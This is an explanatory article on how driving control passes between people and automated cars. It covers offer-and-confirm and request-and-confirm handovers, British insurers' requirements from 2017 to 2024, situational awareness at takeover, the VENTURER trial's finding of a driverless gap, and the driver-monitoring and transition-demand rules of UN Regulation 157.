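# Offer-and-confirm and request-and-confirm handovers in automated vehicles, and whether they ensure situational awareness

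## How driving passes between a person and an automated car

An automated car can do all of the driving on some roads and in some conditions. Outside those, a person has to drive, so the driving often passes between person and car during a single journey. *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body BSI, calls this change a handover, whether it is from person to car or from car to person.

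Activation is the handover from driver to car, and takeover is the handover from car to driver. BSI lists "takeover" as a synonym for handover, which blurs an important difference. At activation, the car's sensors are already running, but at takeover the driver may not have looked at the road for half an hour.

### One motorway journey

In an offer-and-confirm handover, the car offers a change of role, and the change takes effect only when the driver confirms it. For example, a commuter whose car can drive itself only on motorways drives from home to the junction. Once she has joined the motorway and the software detects that the traffic, weather and lane markings are within its limits, the car displays a message offering to drive. She presses a button, and the car takes over. *Automated Vehicles* (2018), a consultation paper from the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, the public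 bodies that review the law in Britain, treats motorway-only systems as a likely early form of the technology.

For the next forty minutes she answers emails. While the car drives itself, she is a user-in-charge in British law, meaning someone who is in position to operate the controls but is not the driver. Some way before her exit, the car alerts her that she will have to drive. Engineers call this alert a takeover request or a request to intervene, and in law and regulation it is called a transition demand. She puts the phone down, looks up, takes the wheel and confirms. A moment later she is driving at 70 mph towards a slip road, among vehicles she has never seen before. This is a request-and-confirm exchange because the car keeps driving until she confirms.

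Researchers often time this last episode. BSI defines takeover time as the interval from the start of the request to the driver's first significant intentional intervention, usually a deliberate movement of the wheel or a pedal, or a press of an override switch. The measurement ends at that first action, whether or not the driver understands the situation by then.

### Planned and unplanned takeovers

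The commuter's takeover was planned, because her exit was on the map from the beginning and the car could choose when to alert her. Other takeovers arise during the trip because an automated system is built to work only within its operational design domain, which is a set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. *J3016* (2021), the reference document for these terms from the engineering association SAE International, gives the example of a feature that works only on motorway-type roads, in slow traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Some of these conditions are fixed, but others, such as traffic, can change within a minute.

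The limits of the domain can also be flexible. In another SAE example, a car that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded, and continues by using a digital map and the vehicle ahead instead. When the lines disappear again for longer, the car issues a request. Because no request came at the first gap, a person in the driving seat would have had no reason to expect one at the second.

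*Levels of Automation*, an explainer from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car industry body, gives the approaching end of a motorway and a snowstorm as examples of when a driver might have to take over. The driver gets the same kind of alert in both cases, but in the snowstorm she has less warning and the road is harder to drive on. Unplanned takeovers tend to happen because something has made the driving difficult (SAE's examples include a crash scene ahead and a failed radar sensor), so drivers often have the least time to prepare when conditions are most demanding.

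Sometimes a person must take over without a request from the car. If a front tyre bursts while the car is driving itself in stop-and-go traffic, SAE International expects the person to feel the car pull to one side and steer it to the shoulder unprompted. In *Level 3 Automated Driving*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation also warns of rare mechanical failures in which the car may not issue a request. A rule that the driver must confirm before the driving changes hands cannot apply in such cases, because there is no request to confirm.

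### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

The importance of a takeover depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the car can drive wherever a person could). The levels that matter for handovers are 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who watches the road and who handles the fallback, which is dealing with the situation when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

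| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The car, under the driver's supervision | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The car | The car | The person in the driving seat |
| 4 | The car | The car | The car |

At Level 2 the car steers and keeps its speed and distance, but the person has to watch throughout and step in when needed. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, sums this up as "You drive, you monitor." Strictly speaking, the person is still driving, although with her feet off the pedals it can feel as if the car has taken over. People are poor at this sort of watching. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, a robust finding of human factors research (the study of how people work with machines) is that the less people have to do, the more likely they are to become drowsy, inattentive or distracted.

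At Level 3 the car also watches the road, so the person may stop watching it. She must stay "receptive", meaning able to turn her attention to a request to take over or to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring, which a person can do without having monitored the phone. After making the request, a Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then has to drive or bring the car to a safe stop.

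The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found this distinction subtle and problematic. The person is free not to watch the road, yet within seconds of an alert she may need to know everything that watching would have told her. They also relayed an objection from Bryan Reimer, a human factors researcher at MIT, that Level 3 presupposes a system that can recognise it needs help, raise the alarm and keep driving safely in the meantime, but cannot stop safely by itself. The commissions thought this combination might be rare in practice.

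SAE's 2021 text partly answers the objection. A Level 3 car may be able to stop itself safely in some circumstances, for instance when there is a clear shoulder beside it. It is still Level 3 because, unlike a Level 4 car, it cannot guarantee this everywhere in its domain. The person in a Level 4 car may still receive a request, and she may have good reason to accept it, but if she sleeps through it the car handles the situation alone. SAE International has since reworded its short descriptions of the levels, and the new ones describe the human's role more bluntly. According to a reseller's listing of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), Level 3 is now described as automated driving "with human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction", while at Level 4 human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

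If nobody takes over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. This leaves it stationary and stable, a state called the minimal risk condition. BSI gives two examples of how much the manoeuvre can vary. A car on a fast road with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and put its hazard lights on, whereas a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt where it is.

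How "minimal" the risk is depends on where the car stops. A car that stops in its lane may be safe on one road and in great danger on another. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission mention a level crossing and the outside lane of a motorway as places where nobody would want to be stationary. An unexpected stop also risks a collision from behind. So even at Level 4 a good takeover is often better than none, and the people on board may be tempted to drive to avoid being stranded. But a bad takeover could easily be worse than the stop, so the state of the person who takes over matters.

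### What the driver has to know

The usual framework for that state is situational awareness. In the 1980s, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, each building on the one before. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (Sester, Vollrath and Cheng, 2021) restates them as perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen in the next few seconds.

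One of their examples illustrates the levels. An obstacle is 100 metres ahead in the driver's lane, and traffic is dense in the lanes alongside. The driver must first see both the obstacle and the traffic. She must then understand that the traffic prevents her from changing lanes to avoid the obstacle. Finally, she must anticipate having to brake to a standstill, and start braking early enough. At 70 mph, a car covers 100 metres in about 3.2 seconds.

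A driver who has been watching the road already understands most of this scene. Drivers build up that understanding from intermittent glances ahead and into the mirrors. Someone who has been reading email has no such glances to draw on, and this affects each of Endsley's levels of situational awareness differently.

Perception is the easiest part of situational awareness to recover, because much of what the driver missed is still visible when she looks up. But the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission point out that a returning driver may need to know about hazards shown on road signs the car has already passed. Understanding depends on context that builds up over minutes, such as that the van on the left has been drifting or that traffic is bunching because a lane closes ahead. Anticipation suffers most directly, because it needs at least two looks at the same thing. After a single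 glance in the mirror, a driver knows where a motorcycle is but not how fast it is gaining.

How long drivers take to rebuild situational awareness has to be measured in experiments. Sester and colleagues, whose paper proposes a research idea and reports no new data, cite eye-movement studies suggesting that drivers who already have control still need more time to perceive everything relevant. They also note that early recommendations of three to five seconds for a takeover came from the average times of expert drivers who were just waiting for the request, as few commuters would be. In 2018 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found it hard to see how a person who had not already been watching could become aware quickly enough to avert an accident, except in slow and predictable settings such as motorway traffic jams. They were considering urgent takeovers, and their concern has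 less force where the car can give long notice of a planned one.

### Three ways to be miscalibrated

A driver can be confident in a clear picture of the road that was accurate a minute ago but is now wrong. A driver is calibrated if her picture of the road, her expectations of the car, and her steering and braking responses all match the actual conditions at the moment of takeover. Any one of these can be wrong even when the other two are right.

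The most familiar mistakes are about the road scene. A driver might look up, check her mirrors, and think the lane beside her is empty because a motorcycle there is in her blind spot. Or she might assume the speed limit hasn't changed since she last looked. In both cases she has perceived some of the scene and would honestly report that she knew what was around her.

The second is what the car will do. Trained pilots and drivers alike become overconfident after long trouble-free use, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found evidence that people go on relying on automation even when told that it is unsafe to do so. For example, a man on an English motorway moved into the passenger seat while a driver assistance system kept his car moving at 40 mph. Users can also come to trust a system too little if it raises too many false alarms.

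One car may have several automated features at different levels, each with its own limits. Under BSI's definition, a takeover request may require the driver to perform some or all of the driving task. After taking over, the driver may therefore still have speed control or lane-keeping running, or no automation at all. If she wrongly believes the car is still keeping its distance from the lorry ahead, she can brake too late even though she sees the lorry.

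The third is how the car responds to its controls. SAE International uses the example of a faulty brake that makes a car pull slightly to the left whenever it slows, which a driver at Level 2 should notice and a Level 4 system corrects by itself. If a person takes over from a system that has been correcting this pull for twenty miles, the car will pull to the left when she first brakes, and nothing she could see through the windscreen would have warned her.

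The mismatch can occur without a fault. If a given angle of the front wheels traced the same circle at every speed, the sideways acceleration would be *v*²/*R*, where *v* is the speed and *R* the radius of the circle, so the same steering movement would have four times the effect at 60 mph as at 30. Real cars typically run somewhat wide as they go faster, which reduces this increase but does not eliminate it. A system built for traffic jams returns the driving to the person when the jam clears. She last steered in a crawling queue, and within moments she is steering at motorway speed. Ordinarily a driver adjusts to the difference without noticing, because she has steered at every speed in between. Over longer periods, pilots who rely on automation can lose some of their manual skill, and there is no obvious reason why drivers would not.

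### Accepting the role and being able to perform it

The commuter's button press is good evidence that she noticed the signal. If the button is hard to press by accident and its meaning is clear, the press is also good evidence that she accepted the role of driver. But she can press it without having seen the motorcycle, without knowing which features are still running, and without going on to steer by the right amount.

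SAE International defines its levels of driving automation by roles, and a role is what the design expects of someone, not necessarily what that person does. For example, a driver using adaptive cruise control who fails to monitor the road "still has the role of driver" even while neglecting it. In another of its examples, the glass falls out of a car's left side mirror while a Level 3 system is driving. SAE International does not expect the person in the driver's seat to notice, because the loss is not apparent and does not impair the system's driving. If the car then requested a takeover and she confirmed, she would accept the full role of driver, but she might not learn about the mirror until she wanted to change lanes.

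## The British insurers' offer-and-confirm requirement

After a crash, a motor insurer needs to know who was driving, because this determines who can claim. British drivers must be insured for injuries they cause to other people, but not for their own injuries. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims, including the person in the driving seat. The commuter can therefore claim against her car's insurer if the car runs into a lorry just before she takes over, but not if she drives it into the lorry just afterwards. Thatcham Research and the ABI's *Insurer Requirements for Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore treats identifying the driver at the time of an incident as critical.

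The Association of British Insurers (ABI) is the industry's trade body, and Thatcham Research is a vehicle safety and repair centre that advises insurers and carmakers. From 2017 onwards they published a series of conditions that a car should meet before anyone calls it automated, and offer-and-confirm was one of the earliest.

### Activation with a planned hand-back

The 2017 conference paper *Defining & Regulating Automated Driving*, by Matthew Avery of Thatcham and Iain Knight of Apollo Vehicle Safety, listed what an automated car would have to do. Avery and Knight wanted drivers to enter automated mode only through "a properly planned and executed 'offer and confirm' process".

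The process requires more of the car than of the driver. Before offering to drive, the car has to check the type of road, the traffic, the road surface, the weather, its data connection and the speed limit. It must also have identified the planned journey, confirmed that it is safe, and determined where automated mode will become available and where the driver will have to take over again. On a strict reading of the requirement, a car with no destination entered could not offer to drive, or could offer to drive only as far as a fixed point such as the end of the motorway.

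The confirmation in this paper applies to activating the automated mode. For handing control back to the driver, Avery and Knight relied on making surprises rare. In automated mode, the car would have to handle every situation that could reasonably be expected, without help. On a motorway, that includes people standing on the hard shoulder beside a broken-down car, though not necessarily people walking in a running lane. If a sensor or map connection failed, the car would need enough backup equipment to continue at least to a "safe haven" it had already identified, perhaps at reduced speed. Pulling over wherever the fault occurred would not be enough. The human driver could not count as one of the backups.

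Under these rules the commuter would know, when she activated the system, roughly where she would be driving again. This would help her situational awareness, because she could finish her email two miles before that point and start watching the traffic. But the advantage depends on whether the car can keep to the plan.

### Assisted or automated, with nothing between

Alongside the offer-and-confirm process, Avery and Knight divided all cars into two categories, automated and assisted. Driving is automated if the law lets the person ignore the driving task completely for at least part of the journey, which they equated with SAE Levels 4 and 5. Levels 1 to 3 are assisted driving, however the manufacturer markets them. Level 3 counts as assisted because it needs a person as its fallback.

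Avery and Knight thought SAE's levels were useful to engineers but too complicated for the public, since a driver deciding whether she may read a document needs a yes-or-no answer. The international working group on steering rules was defining its own categories at the time, which they also thought were too complex.

The human factors evidence also worried them. They cited a 2016 study by the Japanese laboratory NTSEL in which drivers of highly automated vehicles who had nothing else to do were much more likely to become drowsy than people driving manually. The most affected person showed the first signs after three minutes. However, they summarised De Winter's 2014 review as finding that people who stay motivated can be more aware of their surroundings under automation than in manual driving, while drowsy or distracted people are less aware. Nearly all of these studies used simulators, a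 limitation Avery and Knight acknowledged.

Thatcham's own model estimated that few new crashes would occur because people supervised Level 2 systems badly or failed as the fallback for Level 3 systems. It estimated that the emergency braking and similar features sold with these systems would prevent about ten times as many. Avery and Knight based their case for the dividing line on other concerns: public confusion, the difficulty of pricing so many different systems, and the rare but terrible event of a car stopped in a fast lane because its driver had not responded to a takeover request.

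Avery and Knight warned that the model's absolute numbers were uncertain, since few such cars were on sale and manufacturers seldom published detailed trial results. The model also assumed that people in Level 3 cars would have no more freedom to do other things than people in Level 2 cars. They expected that if regulators allowed other activities, many more people would buy Level 3 cars and the number of additional crashes would change substantially.

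### From activation to every transfer of control

In August 2017 a group of insurers led by the ABI published a white paper, *Regulating Automated Driving*. Autovista24's *Insurance firms unite to highlight confusion of autonomous technologies* (2017) reported that the distinction between assisted and automated driving was fundamental to the white paper. Thatcham Research listed AXA, Aviva, Zurich and the Lloyd's market among the backers, so this was close to a common industry position.

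Three months later, Thatcham Research's *Insurers set out criteria for what drivers should expect from vehicles* listed ten criteria for a "truly automated" vehicle. The fourth, headed "Clear handover", requires that "transfer of driving control follows a clear 'offer and confirm' process". It doesn't specify the direction of the transfer, so it covers takeover as well as activation.

Two of the other criteria show that by November 2017 the insurers expected some unplanned takeovers, which Avery and Knight had tried to design out. The sixth requires adequate and appropriate notice when a car "needs to unexpectedly hand back driving control", but does not specify how many seconds. The seventh requires a safe stop if the car cannot continue or the driver does not take over.

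Extending the process from activation to takeover changes what the exchange checks. At activation, the car must check that it can handle the road ahead before offering to drive. The driver, who has been watching the road, then agrees. At takeover, the person resumes driving, so an equivalent process would check her fitness, such as whether she is awake, has looked in the mirrors and knows which exit she wants. The exchange alone includes no such check, so the car has only her confirmation that she is ready.

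*Assisted and Automated Driving Definitions*, a technical assessment of June 2018, proposed that a request to hand over the driving should take effect only when the human driver confirms it, according to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission. They said the proposal should be read in light of the ABI's view that only Level 4 cars, which can reach a minimal risk condition by themselves, should count as self-driving. The driver could always decline to confirm, because such a car would never depend on her to stay safe.

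The commissions' account and the ten criteria both use "offer and confirm" for all these exchanges. "Request-and-confirm" is a descriptive label for takeovers. The separate label is useful because the driver can ignore an offer for the rest of the journey without consequence, but if she ignores a request, the car will eventually stop.

### Monitoring the driver, and then dropping the phrase

The extended exchange of 2017 required the car to establish whether the driver would take over. In 2019 the insurers began asking for some check on the driver's condition as well. Thatcham Research's *‘Guardian Angel’ role for Automated Driving systems vital to safe implementation* announced twelve principles that September. Avery said the car needed an effective driver monitoring system to ensure a safe handover and to make sure the driver was available. Motoring Research's *Autonomous alert* also lists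 user monitoring among the twelve.

The principles anticipated cars that were limited to motorways and could require the driver to take back control "at any point". Until then, the driver could text, email or watch a film, but only on the car's own infotainment screen, so that the car could bring her attention back to the road at fairly short notice.

In their 2017 paper, Avery and Knight wanted a car that handled every reasonable situation without intervention, whereas the 2019 car "can bring the driver back into the loop" when it cannot handle a scenario. Thatcham Research had not formally changed its criterion for automation. Earlier in 2019 it had repeated that insurers would not recognise a system as automated if it relied on the driver to maintain safety, and the September principles still required the car to find the safest manoeuvre by itself if the driver didn't respond. Under SAE's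 definitions, a car that can always do this is at Level 4. But the 2019 car would turn first to the driver in situations that the 2017 car was meant to handle alone.

The eight requirements of 2024 go further in the same direction and no longer use the words "offer and confirm". Thatcham Research and the ABI instead require that if a user can switch self-driving on and off, it must be "absolutely clear" to her that she is engaging it or reverting to manual driving. The manufacturer can choose how to achieve this. A button press could meet the requirement, and so could a firm grip on the steering wheel if the driver could not mistake what she had done.

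While the car drives itself, it must monitor how attentive the user-in-charge is. After a system failure, the car must issue a transition demand and give her an appropriate amount of time to respond. If she cannot or does not respond, it must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and find "safe harbour". In 2017, the car was supposed to carry on to a safe haven after a sensor failed, whereas in 2024 it must first alert the user-in-charge.

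The document also notes that manufacturers planned to introduce "conditional automation" (Level 3) in 2025 and 2026, and treats this as a reason to regulate. Avery and Knight had classed Level 3 as assisted. There may be a good reason for the difference, since by 2024 the insurers were responding to a government bill that sorted cars by whether they needed a user-in-charge, and a car with a reliable safe stop could meet their requirements whatever its SAE level. The insurers also state that UN Regulation 157 adopted much of what they had lobbied for. But the document is less clear than their public message of 2017. One passage describes a person using an automated lane keeping system as a driver "acting in a supervisory role", yet it also defines a user-in-charge as someone who is not controlling the car, and the category was created so that this person would not have to supervise.

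### The exchange as a sequence of states

Together, the insurers' requirements determine most of what should happen at each point in a handover. The table shows this for a car with a user-in-charge.

| State | Who is driving | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | The person | If the conditions for automated driving are met, the car offers to drive |
| Offer open | The person | She confirms, and automated driving begins. If she refuses or stays silent, or if the conditions lapse, manual driving continues |
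| Automated driving | The car | As a planned hand-back approaches, or if something fails, the car asks her to drive |
| Request open | The car | She confirms, and manual driving begins. If she refuses or stays silent, the alerts grow stronger, and then the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | The car | The car reaches a safe place and stops |
| Stopped | Nobody | She may start driving again |

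The table follows from one rule, which is that whichever is driving, the person or the car, keeps driving until the person confirms a change. In theory, exactly one of them is therefore driving whenever the car is moving.

The requirement is most valuable when the driver does not respond, because the system stays on until the driver confirms the handover. Under the 2017 draft international rules for lane keeping assistance, by contrast, the car warned a driver who had taken her hands off the wheel for 15 seconds and switched the system off if it still detected no hands after a full minute. Such a driver may be asleep or ill, in which case nobody is steering once the system switches off. Avery and Knight also accepted a one-minute cut-off for assisted driving, but only with a safe stop, in which the car pulls as far out of the running lanes as it can. For automated cars, Avery said in 2019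 that the response "should never mean simply deactivating automation or stopping in a live lane".

A refusal gives the car more information than silence does. Suppose the commuter is dealing with a child who is choking in the back seat, and she presses a button that means "not now". The car can then spend the remaining time looking for a lay-by or a service area. If she doesn't respond, the car has to wait, because she may simply be slow to put her phone away. The insurers' 2017 criteria and 2024 requirements provide for a driver who does not take over, but they don't distinguish a driver who refuses from one who never noticed the request. A manufacturer could reasonably treat the two differently.

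Neither document limits how long an offer stands, or prevents a car from repeating a declined offer every mile until the driver accepts. The driver may also start a takeover herself, for example by taking hold of the wheel because she dislikes how close the car is to a lorry. That single movement then has to serve as both request and confirmation. The 2024 rule that reverting to manual must be absolutely clear to her would at least cover the case where she knocks the wheel with her knee while reaching for a bag and does not realise that she is now driving.

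A confirmation also gives the insurers a time for the handover that the car can record. The last of their ten criteria was that cars record which systems were in use at the time of an accident. The 2024 requirements specify at least 30 seconds of data before a collision and 15 seconds after it, enough to establish whether the car or the human was in control. If a driver confirmed ten seconds before a collision, the record would include the handover.

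### Why the insurers wanted it simple

The most common reason for wanting an explicit exchange is to prevent mode confusion, which means being wrong about which mode a machine is in. A driver who thinks she is in charge when the car is driving will probably do little harm. But if she thinks the car is driving when she is in charge, someone could be killed, because nobody is driving. Requiring her to deliberately confirm any change of mode gives her less opportunity to make this error, because she is likely to remember confirming it.

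The June 2018 paper identified several sources of confusion in cars already on sale. Autovista24's *British insurers concerned over driver awareness of autonomous vehicle capabilities* (2018) mentions names such as Autopilot and ProPilot, uncertainty about how and when drivers should take back control, and systems designed for motorways that also worked elsewhere. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UK insurers announce grading scheme for driver assistance systems* (2018), the warning followed growing reports of crashes in which people had relied too much on such technology. eDriving quoted a Thatcham research head who was concerned that motorists might not know they were "still required to take back control in problematic circumstances".

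Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, reported that more than 70% of drivers in a 2018 survey believed they could already buy a car that drives itself. It had commissioned the survey with Thatcham and Global NCAP. The figure supports the insurers' concern about marketing, but it does not show how many owners misjudged what their own car could do, or how much of the belief came from product names.

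The law has since moved towards the insurers' position on names. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 stops companies from using certain protected terms to market vehicles that are not authorised as automated, and in 2025 the British government consulted on which terms to protect. The remedy for motorway systems that can be activated on other roads is geo-fencing, in which the car uses its location to prevent this. The driver no longer has to remember which roads the system was built for, because the car does not offer automation on other roads.

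The 2019 principles required displays that show at all times whether the car or the user is responsible for driving. A year earlier, Thatcham Research had made the same point about assisted systems, praising those that leave drivers "in no doubt that they remain in control".

A display with two settings matches the law's two categories of responsibility but describes the car's systems less well. In the 2024 requirements, collision protection continues to operate in the background during an unplanned handover, and emergency systems should not switch off automatically when the car leaves its operational design domain. The display may therefore correctly show the commuter that she is driving without showing which functions are still running, such as emergency braking.

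The insurers also came to expect less from training. In 2019 they wanted in-vehicle training so that drivers would understand the automated functions, but in 2024 they wanted a system "inherently simple and intuitive to understand", with the need for training minimised.

There are good reasons for the change. People borrow and hire cars, often in a hurry. Software updates can also change what a car does, which is why the insurers had since 2017 wanted a record of each vehicle's current functions that rental and lease companies could access. Training on an earlier version of the software may be worse than no training. Manufacturers cannot rely on written warnings either. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission noted that people often ignore warnings that look like legal disclaimers, and that repeating a warning does not necessarily help once people regard it as irrelevant.

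The 2024 text still requires the company legally responsible for a self-driving feature to "ensure and validate" that drivers understand the system and their own obligations. This is arguably a heavier duty than providing a lesson, since a company can provide lessons without checking whether drivers learned from them.

All of these reasons concern what the driver believes about the car's mode, its name, where it works, and who is responsible for it. Even the simplest interface does not change what she knows about the road.

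### A confirmation is not awareness

Some of the strongest criticism of relying on a signal came from the insurance industry. AXA, one of the insurers behind the 2017 white paper, took part in a research project near Bristol that tested handovers on a simulator and on the road. The project's insurance and legal report, VENTURER (2018), has a foreword by AXA's technical director and a lawyer from Burges Salmon.

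In the road trial, the investigators noticed a delay between drivers accepting responsibility for the car and starting to control it, which had not been evident in the simulator. During that delay, neither the automated system nor the driver was controlling the car. The investigators concluded that future designs should rely on "evidence of active input" from the driver instead of a signal of acceptance.

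This contradicts the state table, in which a moving car always has a driver. The Bristol car had no driver for a time after every handover in which the driver signalled before taking hold of the wheel. The trial was small, and its drivers knew they might be asked to take over, so it does not show how long the gap would be for someone absorbed in a film. But the gap results from the design of the exchange as much as from the drivers. Any system that gives up control when the driver signals will have this gap, unless the signal is itself an act of driving.

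The insurers' later requirements are at least compatible with the criticism. A diagram in the 2024 document shows an unplanned handover to a responsive driver, with a transition demand, escalating sounds and visual warnings, and the user's engagement. It marks the end of automation as "Driver in Control". The diagram doesn't define control, but a car that kept control until the driver was actually steering would fit the diagram better than one that gave up control when the driver pressed a button.

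Requiring active input would close the gap that VENTURER found, because the car would keep driving until someone else was. But active input does not show that the driver is aware of her surroundings, a weakness the insurers had already described. Avery and Knight cite a 2016 study for the European Commission by Edwards and colleagues, which found that detecting hands on the wheel left room for abuse and was a poor proxy for the driver's awareness of what was around her. Avery and Knight agreed and wanted more direct monitoring of alertness, though they expected the research to take time. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading, or steer in good faith towards a lane she has not checked.

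The car could go further and assess whether the driver's steering and braking are good enough before it hands over control. VENTURER saw difficulties with this. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic assumes that a human can override the machine, which is hard to reconcile with a car that keeps control because it rates her driving as poor. If she overrides it anyway and crashes, a court would have to decide how the car's warning affects her liability.

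The insurers' main answer to the objection is that safety should not depend on the driver's awareness. If the driver is asleep, confused or unwilling, she does not confirm, and the car takes itself somewhere safe. A takeover is then a convenience, so the car can wait for a good one. This reply is strong as far as it goes, and it explains why the insurers insisted on the safe stop in every version of their requirements, even as the wording of the handover changed. VENTURER itself similarly suggests that a Level 4 car should arguably request a handover only when safety does not depend on it.

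The safe stop protects a driver who does nothing much better than one who confirms too soon. Suppose two people receive the same request at 70 mph. The first has dozed off and never answers, so the car slows down and finds a lay-by. The second looks up from her film, presses the button within a second because the noise is annoying, and is now driving. The car could have made a safe stop for her too, but her confirmation cancelled it. Emergency braking may still help her, but the insurers accept that collision avoidance cannot respond fully to every circumstance outside the car's domain.

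The other part of the insurers' answer, monitoring, could catch the second driver. The 2024 requirements also forbid her to sleep or use a mobile phone, and they restrict her other activities to the infotainment system, which the car can presumably interrupt. So the film stops when the request comes, and the car may have some evidence of where she was looking beforehand. But the requirements do not set a minimum level of attentiveness or invalidate her confirmation if she falls short of one. A car could comply by detecting that she is awake and facing forwards, and then accept her confirmation before she has looked in a mirror.

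## UN Regulation 157 and the cars approved under it

The insurers' 2024 requirements set no minimum level of attentiveness for the person who takes over, but an international rule for motorway systems already contained one. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It is a type-approval rule, so the manufacturer must show an approval authority and a technical service (the authority's test organisation) that a model complies before selling it.

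The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited these systems to 60 km/h, a speed for traffic jams. The current series of amendments took effect in January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. The paragraph numbers below refer to that text. Regulators had adopted four supplements to it by June 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022, since updated), a page that tracks the regulation, summarises the supplements as covering matters such as electromagnetic interference and the recording of abandoned lane changes. None of its summaries mentions a change to how the driver takes over.

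Regulation 185, a broader regulation on automated driving systems, reached its final draft in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane keeping systems approved under Regulation 185 from Regulation 157.

### Switching the system on

Under paragraph 6.2.3, the system may become active only after "a deliberate action by the driver", and only if seven conditions hold. The driver must be in her seat with her belt fastened and be available to take over. The system must have passed its self-check and have no relevant fault, and its data recorder must be working. The surroundings must suit the system, and the road must be of the right type. The system is off by default each time the driver starts the car.

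The driver's deliberate action serves the same purpose as the confirmation in offer-and-confirm, but the Regulation does not require the car to make an offer by announcing that it can drive. A manufacturer could let the driver press the button at any time and have the car accept or refuse. If the car refuses, paragraph 6.4.2.1 requires a visible message that the system is unavailable. This guards against mode confusion, since a driver who missed the refusal might let go of the wheel.

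The order of the exchange probably makes little difference for activation, because the car checks the same conditions either way and the driver has been watching the road. A larger departure from Avery and Knight's 2017 proposal is that the driver can activate the system without entering a destination. The Regulation defines a "planned event", such as a motorway exit, as something known in advance, but without a destination the car has no exit to plan for.

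### Checking that someone could take over

While the car drives itself, it has to keep checking that the driver is there. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, paragraph 6.1.2 requires the car to issue a transition demand.

Under paragraph 6.1.3.1, the car must also treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have each shown within the last 30 seconds that she is available. The examples are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and use of a driver-only control. A driver watching a film on the central screen can pass this test by blinking and shifting in her seat, without looking at the road. This is deliberate, because a Level 3 system is meant to let her stop watching the road.

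When the car can no longer establish two criteria, it must warn the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand, and it must then normally wait at least another ten seconds before it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre. If a driver lost consciousness just after meeting both criteria, a car that used each period in full would drive on for 55 seconds before it began to stop, which is more than a mile at 70 mph. The manufacturer can shorten the 30 seconds before the warning and the 15 seconds before the transition demand. The distance is also less alarming because the system is still responsible for all of the driving.

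### The transition demand

For a planned event, the Regulation works backwards from the stop. Paragraph 5.4.2.1 requires the car to ask early enough that, if the driver does nothing, the minimum risk manoeuvre will bring it to a standstill before the event. If the car travels at speed *v* for a waiting time *t* and then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

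The Regulation sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² for braking in this manoeuvre. If the commuter's car stays at 70 mph for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate, it travels 313 metres before braking and another 122 metres while stopping, so it must issue the takeover request at least 435 metres before her exit. Manufacturers can set the request to come much earlier, and they have little reason not to when the takeover is planned.

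For an unplanned event such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must request a handover as soon as it detects the problem. The ten seconds would often be too long if the driver were the only safeguard. A system with a top speed of 130 km/h needs sensors with a forward range of at least 150 metres, and at that speed the car covers 150 metres in just over four seconds. The Regulation therefore requires the car to handle the emergency itself. Under paragraph 5.2.4, it must be able to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked stretch of lane, and under paragraph 5.4.3, the system must keep operating throughout the transition phase, while the request is open.

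The takeover request must include a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Within four seconds it must become more insistent and, unless the car is stationary, include something the driver can feel. The display must show a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Paragraph 6.1.4 requires any film or other entertainment on the car's own screens to stop as soon as the request begins, but this does not stop a film on the driver's phone.

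The regulation also requires the system to operate equipment such as the wipers, demister and lights so that the driver can resume driving at any time. A car that can change lanes should avoid starting a lane change if a transition demand is expected during the manoeuvre.

If the driver has not switched the system off, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. In a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. The ten-second minimum applies only to the car, so the driver can end the phase in the first second.

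The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. If she does not, the car stops with its hazard lights on, and the system remains unavailable until she restarts the engine.

### What counts as attentive

The Regulation allows the driver to take over in several ways during a transition demand. The car checks the driver's attention differently in each, but only one requires it to detect that the driver is attentive.

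| Driver's action | Paragraphs | Result | Check on where she is looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes hold of the wheel | 6.2.5.2 | The system switches off | She must be attentive |
| Steers while holding the wheel | 6.2.5.1, 6.3.1 | The system switches off if she steers with enough force for long enough | Attentiveness affects how much is enough |
| Brakes or accelerates while overriding the system and holding the wheel | 6.2.5.1 | The system switches off | None |
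| Presses the system's own control | 6.2.4 | The system switches off | None |
| Brakes or accelerates without holding the wheel | 6.3.2 to 6.3.4 | She may change the speed, but the system stays on | None |

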